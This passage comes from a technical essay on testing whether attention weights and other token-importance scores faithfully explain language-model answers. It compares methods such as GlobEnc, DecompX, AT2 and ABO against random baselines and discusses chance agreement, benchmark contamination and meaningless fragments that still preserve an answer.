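| GSM8K, o3-mini | 60% | 0.462 | 0.028 | 0.679 | 0.021 | 0.103, 0.114 |
| GSM8K, o3-mini | 50% | 0.332 | 0.014 | 0.533 | 0.014 | 0.058, 0.011 |
| IMDb, o3-mini | 80% | 0.956 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.951, 0.942 |
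| IMDb, o3-mini | 60% | 0.941 | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.755 | 0.893, 0.901 |
| IMDb, o3-mini | 50% | 0.932 | 0.626 | 0.641 | 0.696 | 0.886, 0.893 |
| CosmosQA, Gemini | 80% | 0.879 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.809 | 0.850, 0.837 |
| CosmosQA, Gemini | 60% | 0.846 | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.714 | 0.761, 0.779 |
| CosmosQA, Gemini | 50% | 0.827 | 0.625 | 0.774 | 0.670 | 0.713, 0.734 |

Raiyan and colleagues report a separate random result for each of the two scoring methods, even though random selection doesn't use scores. The two results may simply be different draws, or they may use different units, since Raiyan and colleagues describe GlobEnc as working on words and DecompX on pieces of words. The results are mostly within 0.02 of each other, but on GSM8K at 50 percent one is five times the other.

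On GSM8K, both methods identify tokens that matter. Keeping the bottom 80 percent of tokens means removing the top 20 percent, so this column also tests comprehensiveness. Removing GlobEnc's top 20 percent lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 0.961 to 0.040, compared with 0.373 for removing a random 20 percent and 0.724 for removing GlobEnc's bottom 20 percent.

Random selection does badly on GSM8K because, as in the limes example, it often drops a necessary number. If each problem had four indispensable tokens, randomly keeping 80 percent of the text would give about a 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, chance of keeping all four. The chance would fall to 13 percent when keeping 60 percent of the text and 6 percent when keeping 50 percent. The first set of random results in the table (0.373, 0.103 and 0.058) is close to these figures. This is only a rough model, but it explains why a method that reliably keeps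 the numbers can do so much better than random selection.

A film review usually contains many clues to the same verdict, so random selection does well and a good ranking improves on it only slightly. Keeping the half of the tokens that GlobEnc ranks highest beats keeping a random half by about 0.05 on IMDb, compared with 0.11 on CosmosQA and 0.27 on GSM8K. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models do well on fragments of reviews and passages partly because they saw these datasets in training.

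### Why DecompX did worse than chance on film reviews

DecompX has the best results on GSM8K but does poorly on IMDb. When o3-mini receives only the half of the tokens that DecompX ranks highest, its accuracy is 0.641, compared with 0.696 for the bottom half and 0.893 for a random half. The order is the same at 60 and 80 percent. With half of the tokens, the loss in accuracy across the five models is at most 0.032 for GlobEnc and ranges from 0.081 to 0.325 for DecompX, although Raiyan and colleagues write that classification accuracy falls by 5 to 10 percent.

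A bad ranking cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, because the same selection seems to be adequate for some models and misleading for others. BERT scores the tokens without any input from the model that answers, so all five models should have received the same shortened reviews. Their accuracy on full reviews is almost identical, between 0.949 and 0.957. With only the half of the tokens that DecompX ranks highest, the two Llama models still reach 0.868 and 0.839, whereas GPT-3.5, Gemini and o3-mini fall to between 0.627 and 0.642.

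For o3-mini, the F1 score on DecompX's top half is 0.593, lower than the accuracy of 0.641. If F1 is an average over the two labels and half of the reviews are positive, as in the full IMDb dataset, then o3-mini must have been right on about 98 percent of the reviews with one label and only about 30 percent of those with the other. This would mean that the fragments led it to give most reviews the same label. With random tokens, accuracy and F1 are equal, so there is no sign of such a bias.

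The signs of DecompX's scores might be the cause. If the ranking always used contributions to the same class, such as "positive", the top half of every review would consist mainly of words that favoured that class. The bottom half would then tend to favour the other class, and its F1 score (0.666) is also below its accuracy. But Llama-3 8B's accuracy and F1 score are both 0.868 on what should be the same text, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

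The summaries show a similar oddity. Raiyan and colleagues score them with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. With GPT-3.5, GlobEnc's top 80 percent of tokens scores 0.176, compared with 0.261 for random tokens and 0.282 for the full article. With Llama-3 70B, GlobEnc's top 80 percent scores 0.235, the same as the full article. A poor score with one model is therefore not enough to reject a ranking.

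### What FrugalPrompt's results imply about faithfulness

FrugalPrompt measures how often answers are correct, not how often they match the full-text answers, but for o3-mini the two are close because the model makes few mistakes on the full text. On GSM8K at 80 percent, the accuracies imply a fidelity between 0.69 and 0.76 for GlobEnc's top tokens, between 0.33 and 0.41 for random tokens and below 0.08 for the bottom tokens. These ranges don't overlap, so ranking by fidelity would give the same order.

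The failure of DecompX on IMDb is slightly less certain. Its top half would have a fidelity of 0.60 to 0.68 and its bottom half 0.65 to 0.74, so the top half might not be the worse of the two. But a random half would have a fidelity of at least 0.84, well above both.

The bigger limitation, noted earlier, is that the scores come from a separate model, so FrugalPrompt is better evidence about selecting text than about faithfulness. Its GSM8K results show that a ranking can beat random selection by a wide margin without containing any information about the model under test.

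FrugalPrompt also doesn't contradict GraphGhost's finding that attention is no better than chance on arithmetic. FrugalPrompt uses GlobEnc, which combines attention with the size of the vectors and follows influence through every layer of an encoder. GraphGhost's baseline uses only the raw attention weights in the last layer of the model that writes the answer. One simple way of turning attention into a ranking failed in GraphGhost, and FrugalPrompt suggests that the choice of method can matter a great deal.

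## Why do attention weights sometimes select no better than chance?

An attention weight sets one token's share of the update to another token's vector. It doesn't determine how much information that share contains, or which words the information originally came from. GraphGhost's attention baseline uses only the last layer's attention weights.

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads. To update a token, a head compares the token's vector with the vectors of the tokens available to it and converts the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1. It then adds up the vectors in these proportions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the result for token i as

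yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j, xⱼ is the vector of token j, and f(xⱼ) is its value vector, a transformed version that holds what token j passes on.

### What the weights leave out

A large weight on a very short value vector adds almost nothing, which is why GlobEnc multiplies the two. Kobayashi and colleagues compared weights with value vectors in BERT, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Full stops, commas and the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the end of each paragraph received large weights but generally contributed little. For the end-of-paragraph token, larger weights usually went with shorter value vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words).

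Ranking by attention weight alone would also overrate the influence of common words like "the" and "of". Rarer words tended to have longer value vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but the weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was (0.06).

The choice of layer can matter more than including the value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match each English word with its German counterpart. In the setting that worked best, matching by attention weight had an average error rate of 68.5 percent across layers, but 29.8 percent in the second layer, which did best. Including the value vectors lowered these figures to 60.4 and 25.0 percent. Early layers tended to attend to the German counterpart of the English word the model had just received as input, and later layers to the counterpart of the word it was about to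 output. A baseline that uses one layer therefore tests only that layer, and the last layer may not be the best choice.

By the last layer, information has also moved between the vectors many times, so the vector at one word contains a good deal about other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout, which GlobEnc uses in FrugalPrompt, to account for this mixing. Suppose a two-layer model receives the phrase "25 limes". In the second layer, the answer's attention weights are 0.6 on "limes" and 0.1 on "25". But in the first layer, half the content of the vector at "limes" came from "25", while the vector at "25" kept all of its own. Rollout gives "25" a score of 0.1 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.40 and "limes" a score of 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30, which reverses their order.

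This matters for the fidelity test because the tester removes words from the prompt before any mixing. If the selection keeps "limes" and drops "25", the vector at "limes" no longer contains the number that made it useful.

Rollout still ignores the feed-forward blocks. A block could strengthen the part of a vector that came from "25" and cancel the part that came from "limes" without changing the attention weights in that layer.

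### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so they can't all be zero even when no token is relevant. In language models, much of the weight then goes to the first few tokens, which every later token can attend to. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens attention sinks. Separators and punctuation can play a similar role. Clark and colleagues (2019) suggested that BERT's heads attend to the end-of-paragraph token when no other token is relevant. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token has short value vectors, which supports that explanation.

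Sinks can fill most of a small selection. The limes question has 23 tokens (20 words and 3 punctuation marks), so a retained share of 20 percent gives a selection of five tokens. The weights and lengths below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyssa (first token) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| question mark | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
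| first full stop | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| second full stop | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.060 |
| many | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| each of the other 16 | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0.008 |

Ranking by weight gives four of the five places to the first word and the punctuation. The model receives "Alyssa 32 . . ?" and cannot compute the sum without the 25. Ranking by weight times length produces "Alyssa 25 32 many ?", which contains both numbers. Keeping "Alyssa" as a sink does not help the model, since whichever word comes first in the shortened prompt can presumably serve as the sink.

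This is a plausible cause of a weak attention baseline, but Dai and colleagues did not test it, and it probably doesn't fully explain GraphGhost's result. Sinks take up a limited number of places, so they harm small selections most. In the example, keeping 30 percent of the tokens leaves seven, and ranking by weight then includes both numbers. A random draw of seven tokens would include both only 8 percent of the time. If sinks were the only problem, attention should start to do better than random selection as the retained share grows. Also, if a chat template comes before the question, the first token belongs to the template, so the strongest sink would be outside the question and couldn't be selected.

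A simple way to check would be to exclude punctuation and the first token from the ranking and draw the attention curve again.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already argued for years about whether attention explains a model's output, mostly by studying a much smaller kind of model, a BiLSTM with a single layer of attention on top. A BiLSTM is a network that processes a text in both directions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that this model's attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. They also found that they could often replace the weights with very different ones without changing the prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019) set weights to zero and found that the size of a weight helped predict the effect, but gradients predicted it better.

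Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights directly, so the replacements might be weights that the model would never produce from a real input. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained new models to make the same predictions with different attention, and found that they couldn't change the weights much without hurting performance. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) did a similar analysis but were able to change the weights a lot without hurting performance.

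A weak correlation with gradients is not strong evidence against attention, because the gradients may not be faithful themselves. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, make this objection and use a random baseline instead. They masked the tokens that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared its performance with that of a model retrained after random masking. Their score is the area between the two performance curves, as a percentage of the largest area possible. A score of zero means the method did no better than chance.

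The table gives the scores for the BiLSTM. The last column shows the best of three gradient-based methods on each dataset.

| Dataset | Attention | Best gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia (medical records) | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes (medical records) | 66.5 | 57.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| SST (sentiment of short texts) | 15.7 | 37.8 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 36.5 | 18.7 |
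| bAbI-1 (synthetic questions) | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| bAbI-2 (synthetic questions) | 75.4 | 66.7 |
| bAbI-3 (synthetic questions) | 77.7 | 73.0 |

Attention has the highest score on five of the eight datasets and is far behind only on SST. Some of the leads are small compared with the uncertainty. On the anemia records, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for attention runs from about 1 to 15. Still, the results strongly suggest that attention sometimes identifies the important words.

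The results also depend on what the test removes. On ERASER's e-SNLI dataset, which uses the same kind of sentence pairs as SNLI, keeping only the tokens ranked highest by attention supported the answer less well than keeping random ones. This doesn't strictly contradict the SNLI result, because the classifiers were different.

The BiLSTM results can't be applied directly to a large language model, because the BiLSTM has a single layer of attention and so requires no choice between layers or heads. Madsen and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, but left out its attention because there is no single way to turn the weights of its many heads into one score per token.

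### Learning which heads to use

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, address this problem with AT2, a method that learns from data how much each head should count. In their example of why this might help, the model Phi-3.5-mini used a written report of an American football match to answer a question about the shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to 27, 21 and 25, the field goal distances mentioned in the response. Two other heads attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

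AT2 scores a piece of text s as

score(s) = Σ_ℓ Σₕ θ_ℓₕ · A_ℓₕ(s)

where A_ℓₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ_ℓₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. If every coefficient were equal, the formula would give the same ranking as a plain average over all layers and heads.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 altered versions of each, giving every token an even chance of being hidden from the model. They recorded the probability of the original response for each version, then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the visible tokens tracked that probability as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new prompt then takes less than half as long as running the model on it.

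The first test removed the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. A second test checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of several datasets, including news summarization and question answering. AT2 did consistently better than the plain average and a gradient method, and about as well as scores fitted separately to each example using many removals. The plain average did very badly on Phi-3.5-mini, although earlier work had found it effective on some other models.

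AT2 has an advantage in these tests because it is trained to predict the effect of hiding tokens, and both tests measure that kind of effect. But it doesn't seem to depend much on training on the same task, since coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as task-specific ones.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the keep-only test. Each question in the HotpotQA dataset comes with several passages, only two of which contain the information needed. Keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest gave better answers than keeping all of them or selecting passages by average attention. This is good evidence that attention can find useful text, although the experiment measured answer quality rather than fidelity.

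### Attention from the answer to the reasoning

Attention also works well for choosing among the tokens that a model writes before its answer. *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DynTS, a method that aims to save memory by discarding most of a model's written reasoning. Like GraphGhost's baseline, DynTS scores a token by the total attention it receives from the answer, but it adds up the weights from every layer and head.

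In one example with more than 12,000 reasoning tokens, only 21.1 percent scored above the mean. To test whether such tokens are enough to produce the right answer, Guo and colleagues gave the model the full question and between 2 and 50 percent of its reasoning, then asked for the answer directly. They used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on five mathematics datasets and one dataset of science questions. Keeping the top-ranked 30 percent of the reasoning tokens gave almost the same accuracy as keeping all of them. Keeping random tokens or the lowest-ranked tokens gave much lower accuracy.

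This is compatible with GraphGhost's finding, because Guo and colleagues never remove any of the question. In their examples, the question tokens consistently scored high, while only a few of the reasoning tokens did. If attention in GraphGhost's models is also spread fairly evenly over the question, ranking the question's words by attention would barely separate the important ones from the rest.

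The reasoning also often contains the result, such as the "57" in the limes solution, and the model can copy it. High accuracy would then show that attention can find where the answer already appears, which is easier than finding the question words that determined it.

Another experiment shows how misleading the random baseline can be. Guo and colleagues trained a small network to predict the attention scores as the model writes, and used it to decide which reasoning tokens to keep in memory. The model also always kept the question and the most recent tokens. The table gives the average accuracy over the six datasets, in percent.

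| Older reasoning tokens kept | R1-Llama (8B) | R1-Qwen (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| highest predicted scores | 61.9 | 65.3 |
| random | 42.2 | 61.9 |
| lowest predicted scores | 39.8 | 57.6 |
| none | 59.6 | 63.5 |

On R1-Llama, keeping the best tokens scores almost 20 points higher than keeping random ones, but only 2.3 points higher than keeping no older reasoning. Most of the first gap therefore comes from the harm done by the random tokens. A method can look highly informative next to a random baseline partly because scattered fragments hurt the model's performance.

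### Misplaced scores in long prompts

Learned weights on heads do not completely solve the problem. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a short message, such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. They counted the system instruction, the hidden message and the final question as relevant, and calculated the share of the total token score that each method gave to them.

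On prompts of 10,000 tokens, every existing method in the comparison gave more than 90 percent of its total score to irrelevant text. The figures below show the percentage of the score on relevant tokens for Mistral-7B.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.20 | 0.72 |
| Gradient size | 10.22 | 1.17 |
| AT2 | 20.43 | 5.59 |
| Attention bias optimization | 45.34 | 15.43 |

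The 90 percent figure matters less for a test that uses only the ranking, because thousands of tiny scores on irrelevant tokens can add up to most of the total while the relevant tokens still rank in the top few percent. If every token had the same score, the relevant parts would get 0.72 percent of the total, so about 72 of the 10,000 tokens are relevant. AT2 gives these tokens 5.59 percent of the total, which makes their average score about eight times that of an irrelevant token.

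But some irrelevant tokens do score highly. Zhang and colleagues show a heat-map in which AT2 gives substantial scores to common function words and punctuation in the irrelevant text, as one would expect if attention sinks were affecting it. The measure may also understate the problem, because the system instruction comes first and counts as relevant, so any score a method gives to a sink at the start of the prompt improves the method's result.

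The last row of the table is Zhang and colleagues' own method, attention bias optimization (ABO). It adds a number αᵢ to the comparison score of each input token, before the model converts these scores into attention weights. The same number applies in every layer and head, so increasing it makes the whole model attend more to that token. For each prompt, ABO searches for the numbers that minimize

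L(α) = −log p(target | x, α) + λ · Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

The first term is small when the target answer is probable. The second term penalizes the numbers after the function σ maps each one into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The largest numbers end up on the tokens where extra attention most supports the answer.

This measures something slightly different from ordinary attention. A token may score highly because the model would benefit from attending to it more, even if the model paid it little attention when producing the original answer. Zhang and colleagues picked 50 school mathematics problems that a model had got wrong by misreading the question, and increased the attention to the words it had neglected. The model then solved 45 of the 50. This clearly shows that attention affects the answer, but it doesn't test a ranking, because people chose the words.

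The pruning experiment removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured the model's accuracy, in percent, on what remained. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Tokens kept | Equal scores | Gradient size | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 41.0 | 56.0 | 65.1 |
| 5% | 0.0 | 10.1 | 36.2 | 51.2 |
| 3% | 0.0 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 15.6 |

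Pruning with equal scores presumably amounts to removing tokens at random. AT2, which uses only attention weights and learned coefficients, does far better at every retained share. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as multiple choice, so even guessing should sometimes be right. The accuracies of zero therefore suggest that the model no longer gave a valid option, perhaps because pruning had removed the options or the question. Some of AT2's lead may then come from keeping the instructions readable.

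### What a last-layer average can show

GraphGhost's result leaves little reason to trust a common kind of heat-map, average last-layer attention, when it is used to explain a small model's answer to an arithmetic problem.

The result cannot show that attention in general captures only surface correlations. In these models, only attention moves information from one token to another. If the answer 57 depends on the 25 in the question, some attention head must have passed that information on, either directly or through the model's written solution. An average over the last layer can easily miss this transfer, which may have happened in an earlier layer or in one head out of many.

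To support the broader claim, GraphGhost's comparison would need stronger attention baselines, such as AT2, rollout, or weights multiplied by the lengths of the value vectors. AT2 would be the most informative because it has beaten random selection in a keep-only test on long prompts. If AT2 also failed on the arithmetic questions, the choice of layer or heads would be a much less likely explanation for the weakness.

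## What does a preserved answer show?

If a model gives the same answer after losing 70 percent of its prompt, the remaining 30 percent was enough to produce that answer. This does not show that the model relied on those tokens when it had the whole prompt, because it may have guessed or already known the answer, or the kept text may contain it.

### Agreement by chance

A model with only a few answers to choose from will sometimes repeat its earlier choice by luck. Let p_full(a) be the share of full prompts to which the model gives answer a, and p_reduced(a) the share of perturbed prompts to which it gives that answer. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would agree at a rate of

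p_c = Σₐ p_full(a) · p_reduced(a)

Correcting the fidelity F for this rate gives

corrected fidelity = (F − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

This score is 0 when the answers agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Statisticians use the same formula, called Cohen's kappa, to measure agreement between two people who label the same items.

If four options are used equally often, the chance agreement p_c is 4 · 0.25 · 0.25 = 0.25, and correcting for it reduces a fidelity of 0.50 to (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.33. Dai and colleagues describe no such correction for the 0.5 level, which only GraphGhost passed on ARC with Qwen3. The correction hardly matters on arithmetic problems, because two unrelated numbers rarely match.

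Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. Suppose a model labels 80 percent of full reviews positive and 95 percent of one method's fragments positive. The chance agreement is then p_c = 0.80 · 0.95 + 0.20 · 0.05 = 0.77, so a fidelity of 0.80 has a corrected value of only 0.13.

The formula's weakness is that it uses only the overall frequency of each answer. A model might choose A, B, C and D equally often across a dataset and still identify the right option on many items without reading the question. Its answers on the full and reduced inputs would then agree far more than 25 percent of the time with no help from the kept tokens.

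It is better to measure the floor directly by running the test at a retained share of 0 percent. The tester removes every token that the method ranks, keeps the exempt text (the instructions, the chat template and perhaps the answer options), and records the fidelity F₀. F₀ reflects the model's actual biases in guessing, such as favoring option A, and anything the model can infer from the exempt text. It then replaces p_c in the correction.

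*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure for finding small parts of an input that are enough to produce a model's decision. The procedure returns nothing if the model reaches the same decision with every feature masked. In that case the decision is a kind of default, and it is hard to say which part of the input was responsible for it.

A zero-retention run also shows which answers depend on the question. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are preserved with nothing kept, and 70 are preserved with the top 20 percent. The correction gives (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.50. But if 36 of the 70 are among those 40, the selection preserved 34 of the 60 answers that depended on the question, or 57 percent. This second figure is easier to interpret and requires no extra runs.

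A language model given no question may reply that the question is missing. F₀ would then be close to zero, although the same model might start guessing once it received two or three words. Instructing the model in every run to choose an answer, even if the question is missing or incomplete, makes F₀ comparable with the rest of the curve.

The floor run is still needed alongside the random baseline. Random tokens often carry information about the answer, so a high random curve could mean either that the model guesses well or that the prompt is repetitive. The floor helps distinguish these two cases.

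### Answering without the question

Models can be surprisingly accurate on multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer options from three datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, by up to 0.33 in accuracy. Neither memorization alone nor a preference for particular options considered one at a time seemed to explain this. The models were apparently comparing the options with each other, and could sometimes infer the missing question.

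*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 newer models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC, MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). All the models scored well above chance from the answer options alone, and GPT-5 reached an accuracy of 0.557 on ARC. If GPT-5 gets nearly every question right with the full text, about 55 percent of its answers would stay the same if the entire question were removed. Correcting for that floor would lower a fidelity of 0.70 to 0.33, compared with 0.60 if the tester assumed a floor of 0.25.

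The floor varies by model and dataset. GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command-R scored about as well on SuperGPQA without the question as with it when they answered without reasoning first. Letting them reason widened the gap noticeably. A floor measured for one model, or without reasoning, can't be reused for another set-up.

To find out how the models managed, Balepur and colleagues examined 180 pieces of written reasoning by three models on ARC. Some used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated options that were false in themselves, or guessed what the question had been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83 percent of the time if it got the item right, but only 9 percent of the time if it got the item wrong. A difference this large is hard to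 dismiss, although written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence.

They conclude that success without the question isn't always a flaw in the model or the benchmark, since inferring a hidden question takes skill. That seems right as a judgement of ability. In a token-importance test, though, a model that can do this would give the same answer under any ranking of the question's words, whether it uses skill or a shortcut, so the preserved answer is no evidence for the ranking being tested. It also doesn't show that the model ignores the question when it has it, because the question and the options may each be enough to reach the same answer.

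### Memorized benchmarks or repeated cues?

A model might also remember a test item from its training data and need only a few words to recognize it. Raiyan and colleagues suspect this in FrugalPrompt, where performance on film reviews, summaries and commonsense questions held up well when they kept random tokens. They say this "strongly suggests potential task contamination", since the correct answers are easy to find online. They take the steep decline on GSM8K's mathematics problems as a sign that the models needed the text there.

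They report no direct test of memorization, such as asking a model to continue a review from its opening words. The results on GSM8K, whose problems and solutions are just as easy to find online, also weaken the inference. If recognizing an item were enough to preserve its answer, some of the GSM8K answers should have survived too, but accuracy with a random half of the tokens was only 0.058.

A simpler explanation is that long reviews repeat their cues, whereas solving a mathematics problem requires all of its numbers. If four words in a review each reveal the verdict, a random half of the text will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 percent. This is not far from the 0.886 on film reviews, and it doesn't depend on memorization.

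Carter and colleagues found this kind of repetition in beer reviews. They trained a small network to predict a reviewer's rating of a beer's aroma. In one favourable review, they found three non-overlapping sets of words, each enough on its own for the network to predict a high rating.

Keeping only the bottom half of the tokens in GlobEnc's ranking gave an accuracy of just 0.626 on film reviews. Repeated cues explain this easily, because GlobEnc had put most of the cues in the top half. Memorization could also explain it, but only if the bottom half also lacked the words that would let a model recognize the review. For summaries, it is doubtful that the answer is preserved. Keeping a random half of the article lowered GPT-3.5's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, from 0.039 to about 0.02.

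None of this rules out contamination. An intermediate possibility is that the model sees the title of a famous film, recalls that critics disliked it and answers "negative" without having seen the review during training. Replacing titles and names, or using reviews written after the model's training ended, would remove this source of help. But on the available evidence, strong performance on random tokens mostly indicates that the text is repetitive.

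### Answers that survive on meaningless fragments

A model can keep its answer even when the remaining words make no sense to people. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word ranked least important and stops before the prediction changes. One example paired a paragraph about Nikola Tesla with the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the question was reduced to "did", the model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

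This was typical. Questions from this dataset (SQuAD) shrank to 2.3 words on average, and sentences from SNLI to 1.5. People scored 32 out of 100 on the reduced SQuAD questions, compared with 81 on the originals. When asked to choose between a reduced input and one with words removed at random, they were split almost evenly.

A ranking that put "did" first would get a perfect score for fidelity on the Tesla item. So either the test is unsound or the model is doing something odd, and researchers disagree about which.

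Feng and colleagues argue that an answer can be preserved because of a flaw in the model. One of their paragraphs describes where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and "Broncos" gets the lowest importance score. Without that word, the question doesn't specify a team, but the model's confidence in its answer, Stanford University, hardly changed. They argue that the low score was accurate because the model made little use of the name. They attribute this to overconfidence, since the model was never trained to give low confidence on inputs that don't support any answer.

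As a remedy, they fine-tuned the models to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ · Σ H( f(y | x̃) )

The first sum rewards correct answers y on normal inputs x. In the second, H is the entropy of the model's predictions on a reduced input x̃, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. SQuAD accuracy barely changed (77.4 before and 78.0 after), but the average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", which people can more or less understand.

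But overconfidence can also be an argument against the test. If the model is confident about "did" because it never learned to handle such inputs, its answer shows how it treats strange fragments rather than how it processed the original question. Importance scores can also change abruptly as words are removed. In another SQuAD question, removing a single unimportant word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. The words that support an answer in a fragment may therefore have contributed differently in the full text.

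The Tesla item also has a more ordinary explanation. Feng and colleagues reduced only the question and left the paragraph whole, so the model may have picked the phrase in the paragraph that looked most like an answer. Running the model with no question tokens would show whether an empty question produced the same answer as "did".

### Are the fragments real evidence?

Experiments on images provide the strongest case that such fragments reflect something real. Carter and colleagues had defined a *sufficient input subset* as a smallest set of features S that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold:

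f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the input with everything outside S masked. To find such a subset S, the method masks features one at a time, each time masking the one whose loss lowers the output least. It then restores features in reverse order until the output passes τ. To find further subsets, it masks the first subset and starts again.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used the same masking order to keep 5 percent of the pixels in images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. People could identify only 19 percent of the resulting images. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, in percent.

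| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full images | full images | 92.5 |
| full images | selected 5% of pixels | 92.5 |
| full images | random 5% of pixels | 10.0 |
| selected 5% of pixels | selected 5% of pixels | 92.5 |
| random 5% of pixels | random 5% of pixels | 50.3 |

Carter and colleagues' argument rests mainly on the fourth row, where new networks trained on the selected pixels alone did as well on new images as networks trained on whole images. They conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, which networks use although people can't see them. On this view, a faithful explanation should look meaningless to people when the model relies on such patterns.

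The pixel selection is the weak point. For every image, including the test images, the program chose pixels that preserved the class predicted by a network given the whole image. The positions of the kept pixels could therefore encode that prediction, and a new network could learn to decode it. This would explain why the new networks match the original network's accuracy so closely.

The fragments also transfer poorly between networks trained on full images. One network classified its own fragments with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second network of the same design reached only 25.8 percent on them. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that each network relies on different patterns, but it is equally consistent with the search having found pixels that happen to trigger one particular network. Feng and colleagues' text fragments transferred better. A second model gave the same prediction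 on 81.3 percent of reduced SNLI sentences, where chance would be about a third. Single words may be more likely to carry a pattern that several models learn, and SNLI is known to contain such patterns.

When a meaningless fragment is enough to preserve the answer, I think that is a fact about the model, not a measurement error. But such fragments undermine the inference from "this fragment is enough" to "this is what the model used". The risk of a mistaken inference is greatest for methods that search for tokens preserving the answer, since a long search can find accidental triggers. It is smaller for an attention ranking, which is made without checking whether the answer is preserved.

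Feng and colleagues' models had to give one of a fixed set of answers, whereas a modern language model can reply that "did" is not a question. More recent work suggests that the text left after cutting a language model's prompt can be fairly intelligible. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cuts down the worked examples in a prompt using delta debugging, which programmers use to find the smallest input that triggers a fault. The method undoes any cut that changes the model's behaviour. It mostly kept the logical structure of the examples, such as identifiers and logical expressions, and removed the ordinary prose. This is somewhat reassuring, but only about the examples in a prompt, not the question itself.

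### When the kept tokens contain the answer

Preserving the answer is trivial if the kept tokens include it, such as the "57" from the model's own working on the limes question. Fidelity would then be close to 1 at a very small retained share, even if the method ranked the words of the question badly. It is safest to build the perturbed prompt from the question alone, as DDigimon does.

Kept reasoning can give away the answer even after the exact answer is removed. "25 + 32 =" doesn't contain 57, but it gives the model the numbers and the operation, and finding those was the hard part of the problem. In a multiple-choice question with four options, a sentence that rejects A, B and C reveals that the answer is D. A tester who wants to include reasoning tokens should at least report the fidelity with those tokens alone, without the question. If that fidelity is already high, the tokens selected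 from the question add little.

### Controls that separate the cases

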